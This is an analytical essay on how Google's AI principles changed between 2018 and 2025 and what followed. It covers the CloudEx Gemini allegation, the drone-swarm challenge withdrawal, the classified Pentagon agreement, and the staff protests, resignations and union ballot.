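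The most specific allegation about how Google's AI was used appeared in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). A former Google employee had filed a complaint, with internal documents, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 Google Cloud received a support request from an Israeli military email address. The name on it matched an employee of CloudEx, a technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The customer wanted help making Gemini, Google's main AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. The customer eventually said the problem had resolved itself.

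Google replied that it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. It said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage" impossible. The Post noted that Google's separate video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. If Gemini cost about the same, $200 would buy roughly 22 hours of video beyond the free minutes. That could be enough to test a system before using it elsewhere, but not to support constant surveillance of Gaza.

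Google's defence relies on scale and does not address purpose, and the weapons exclusion had no exemption for small customers. But the complaint gives no specific evidence for its claim that the work was connected to operations in Gaza, and anyone can file a complaint with the SEC alleging wrongdoing. It is also unclear whether the account fell under Nimbus.

Even so, the request complicates the argument that Google could not see what its customers were doing. The customer had described a task much like Project Maven's, and Google's staff treated it as a technical problem.

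### Why a review before signing was not enough

In early 2021 Google's reviewers could not have foreseen everything that dozens of Israeli agencies would do with AutoML over the following decades. Gemini did not exist yet, and the war in Gaza later changed the likely uses of tools that Israel already had. To keep the promise, Google would have had to repeat the evaluation as products and circumstances changed, with at least some information about how the agencies were using the tools.

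Google had little of that information. The employee who spoke to The Intercept in 2022 said the company had no technical capacity to monitor what customers did with its cloud services. Google can see even less of what customers do with models they run offline. Cloud companies also have good reasons not to look, since hospitals and banks pay partly for the assurance that their data will not be inspected. A supplier can reduce the problem by withholding the riskiest tools, as BSR advised, or by reserving the right to investigate and suspend a customer.

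Microsoft's experience suggests that such a right can be useful. In August 2025 Microsoft opened an inquiry after the Guardian reported that the company's cloud stored phone-call data from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. In September it cut off a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense from some services, citing terms that prohibit mass surveillance, according to The Washington Post. EFF pointed out that Microsoft acted only after a public leak. Google might not have been able to cut off services even after a leak under the Nimbus tender, as the Finance Ministry's lawyer described it.

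## The 2025 revision and the contracts that followed

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and four exclusions with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Most of the old objectives are still recognisable, including the commitments to avoid unfair bias, test systems, promote privacy and follow the scientific method. Google dropped the seventh objective and the exclusions on weapons and surveillance.

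The table compares the wording that Google used before the revision with the principles that Google adopted in 2025.

| 2018 text | 2025 principles |
|---|---|
| AI should "be made available for uses that accord with these principles" | No such condition; Google aims at "making breakthroughs broadly available" |
| Google will work to limit harmful or abusive applications | Design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
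| Google will evaluate likely uses | "Due diligence", with no list of what Google will consider |
| Factor: primary purpose and use | No equivalent |
| Factor: nature and uniqueness | No equivalent, but the announcement mentions "widely-available technology" |
| Factor: scale | No equivalent |
| Factor: nature of Google's involvement | No equivalent, but the announcement mentions "bespoke research and development" |
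| Exclusion: overall harm | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Exclusion: weapons | No equivalent |
| Exclusion: surveillance that violates international norms | No equivalent beyond a general promise to promote privacy |
| Exclusion: purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence should align with international law and human rights |

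### Availability without a condition

In 2018 Google promised to make AI available only for uses consistent with its principles. In the 2025 text, wide availability is a goal in itself. The third tenet is largely about giving other people tools to build with, and Google attaches no condition about what they build.

The closest replacement for the duty to evaluate uses is a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" that fit users' goals, Google's responsibility to society, and widely accepted norms of international law and human rights. Under the seventh objective, Google was to judge a customer's goal, but the new promise lists that goal first among the things to serve. Google does not explain which takes priority if a customer's goal conflicts with human rights.

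The 2025 wording on international law is better in one respect, because it is not limited to technologies whose purpose breaks the law, as the old exclusion was. McGregor and Ng had complained in 2018 that this limit ignored the technologies' effects. But Google no longer names anything it "will not" build.

Google kept its test of benefits against risks almost word for word, but changed what it applies the test to, from "potential development and uses" of AI in 2018 to "models and applications" now. This could matter a great deal for a general-purpose model such as Gemini. If Google weighs the model as a whole, the benefits to all its users would outweigh almost any one customer's misuse, so the test would restrain a particular sale only if Google applied it to that sale.

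### The case for the revision

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on, and that companies could now look to common standards from the G7 and others. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

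The first argument is partly right, because nobody can list the likely uses of Gemini before its release, and Google wrote the four factors when it mostly sold narrower tools. But this is a reason to evaluate customers instead of products, since a reviewer can still assess a contract with one ministry. The common standards do not provide a way to do that. Google now bases its reporting on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which covers how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage risks but leaves the choice of customers to the organisation. Competition explains why Google might want military work, but not why it would stop publishing the tests it applies to that work.

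The announcement contains more about evaluation than the principles do. In it, Google promises to be "always evaluating specific work" by weighing benefits against risks, and to consider whether an engagement needs bespoke research or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. The second consideration merges the old factors on involvement and uniqueness, which both tend to favour a supplier of standard products. The old factor on how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use has no direct successor, although reviewers could still consider it as a risk.

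Hassabis has defended the change by saying that "our values and our intent has not changed". He may be sincere, but the seventh objective was a commitment about conduct, which a company can drop without changing its intentions. Outsiders also cannot observe those intentions.

Senator Ed Markey, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, and Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned in 2026, objected to the revision. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls Hassabis telling staff that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment made in advance, and that deciding each case as it arises does not qualify. His argument seems right about the exclusions. The seventh objective had always left most decisions to case-by-case judgement, so by Turner's standard Google gave up less by deleting it than by deleting the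 exclusion on weapons.

### Use policies

Hassabis and Manyika pointed out that Google still had product policies and terms of use, which prohibit things "like illegal use of our services". Google now relies heavily on such policies to limit harmful uses. The *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) refers to Prohibited Use Policies for Google's models and features. The *Progress Report* (2026) describes protections against harmful output and misuse in areas including child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information.

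A use policy is usually part of a contract, so Google can cut off a customer who breaks it. In this respect it is stronger than a principle such as the seventh objective, which no outsider could enforce. But it also moves the initial responsibility from Google to the customer. The customer promises to comply, and Google responds if it learns of a violation rather than evaluating uses beforehand.

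Google may well not learn of misuse by its Cloud customers. In its 2026 account of monitoring, it describes looking for signs of misuse in its consumer products but does not mention Cloud customers. Large customers can also negotiate the terms, as Israel did for Project Nimbus. According to Reuters, the Pentagon had been pressing AI companies to provide their tools on classified networks without the standard restrictions they place on users. A ban on illegal use restrains a government less than anyone else, because governments make the laws and have their own lawyers to interpret them.

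### Reviews of launches

Google's earlier progress reports gave at least a rough number of AI Principles reviews. The governance sections of the 2025 and 2026 reports give no such number, describe no review of a customer contract, and do not mention the Deal Review Committee or the ATRC. Google instead reports more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety, $120 million for AI education, and over 350 exercises in 2025 in which a specialist team tried to make the company's systems produce harmful content.

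Both reports describe a process centered on launch decisions. In the 2025 version, executives with expertise in responsible AI examined test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. By 2026, a forum at Google DeepMind approved model releases, and central risk reviews covered applications. A council of senior managers and Alphabet board members also advised on artificial general intelligence, broadly meaning AI as capable as people.

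These reviews are probably more thorough than those of 2018, at least in testing what a model can do. But selling an existing model to a new customer does not have to involve a launch, and a customer with harmful plans may want a model that passed every review.

Google apparently still reviews some deals. In October 2026 it told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The governance sections of Google's reports do not indicate how many contracts those checks have stopped or changed.

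### The drone-swarm challenge

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. According to The Next Web, the software would convert a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among those selected, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, citing records its journalists had seen.

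Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson also said it wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The public evidence shows that the ethics review preceded the withdrawal, but not that it caused it. Still, Google could have foreseen a staff shortage when it applied, so the review seems the likelier explanation.

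If so, Google's reviewers could still turn down weapons work under the new principles. Even Turner, a strong critic of Google, took the episode as a sign that its ethics review sometimes has real power. The 2018 exclusion on weapons would probably have required the same outcome. But the 2025 text left the reviewers free to decide either way, and other executives could have weighed the same benefits and risks and approved the project.

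Google was also much less open than in 2018, when it cited its AI Principles as a reason for not bidding on JEDI. This time it gave a business reason, and the public learned of the review only because someone showed the records to journalists.

### "Any lawful government purpose"

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the agreements, based on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The planned applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, and all four agreements provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

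The Pentagon then asked the companies to permit every lawful use of their AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products, Fortune (2026) reported. Google accepted, and it signed on 27 April 2026, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon, presumably the one from July 2025.

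The agreement is not public, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's documents on classified networks. Most of what outsiders know about the agreement's terms comes from the technology news site The Information. Reuters relayed the site's report in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) but could not verify it.

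According to The Information, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that, without appropriate human oversight and control, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

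Turner argues that "should not" is not binding. This reading is reasonable because contracts usually express duties with "shall" or "must", though unpublished clauses could give the phrase more force. Even if the wording were binding, it would cover surveillance only within the United States, whereas Google's 2018 exclusion referred to international norms. It would also let AI select targets if human oversight was "appropriate", a word the reported passage does not define. Turner adds that the government could lawfully use AI for mass analysis of data about Americans, because legislators did not write surveillance law with AI in mind.

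The lack of a veto is less surprising, since few governments would let a supplier block a military operation. Google could have asked for weaker rights, such as suspending the service or receiving reports on how the military used it. The reported terms don't make clear whether Google has either.

The duty to adjust safety settings is harder to reconcile with the 2025 principles, in which Google promises safeguards against harmful outcomes. Some adjustments would be harmless. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. But filters can keep working after a sale, even where Google cannot see how the model is used, and Google has agreed to help this customer change them.

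### Google's API defence

Google said it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It told Bloomberg that its deal with the Pentagon included API access. Turner recalls managers reassuring staff that the deal covered only API access.

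This defence closely resembles the deleted fourth factor, the nature of Google's involvement. If the Pentagon only calls a commercial model through an API, Google is supplying a general-purpose tool. The old uniqueness factor would also have helped Google, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. But the 2018 text also required reviewers to consider the primary purpose of the use and how readily the technology could serve a harmful purpose. The API defence addresses neither, though both are obvious concerns with a military customer.

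The defence may also understate Google's involvement. If the agreement amended the July 2025 contract, Google was already building prototypes for the Pentagon and exchanging information with it. Adjusting safety settings on request also goes beyond selling everyone the same product. Under the fourth factor, Google's role looks more like integrating tools for a customer.

API access usually gives the supplier some oversight, because requests pass through its servers. But Turner guesses that the Pentagon's copy of Gemini runs on secure servers with no connection back to Google. Google's product range makes this plausible. EconoTimes reports that in May 2025 Google Cloud announced that the Pentagon had authorised an air-gapped appliance, meaning hardware cut off from outside networks, and said customers could use Gemini at the secret and top-secret levels.

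This leads to Turner's best argument, which is that Google cannot weigh the benefits of a use against its risks without knowing what the use is. It also helps explain why Google could leave the drone challenge and sign the classified agreement within three months. Reviewers could object to the challenge's stated purpose, but the agreement covers any lawful purpose, including some that might have troubled the same reviewers if anyone had described them.

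### The letter and the resignations

Fortune reported that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal after news of it leaked. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work, arguing that only this could guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane or extremely harmful uses. Such a ban would be broader than any in the 2018 principles, but it would address the problem that Google cannot see classified uses.

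Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place. He had already written a 25-page proposal that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control while permitting uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body, including two members from Google Cloud, would have reviewed contracts, with delays limited to ten days. Management could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never evaluated it. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms, in which case Google would have had to give up the deal.

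In 2018 Google responded to the staff protest by letting the Maven contract lapse. In 2026 it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Current and former employees told Fortune that tech workers had lost much of their leverage.

Some employees left. René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner published his account in July. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for responsible use of AI in military and classified settings.

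Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned later that month, had worked on routing electricity through power grids. Biddle reported that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. Earlier she had told Bloomberg that Google answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad". She also wrote that she no longer expected the technology to have a net positive impact on society. The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

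On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the UK's Central Arbitration Committee on behalf of DeepMind staff who object to the military contracts. The unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot on unionisation, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership if the unions succeed. The unions had first sought voluntary recognition, and one of their officers said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith.
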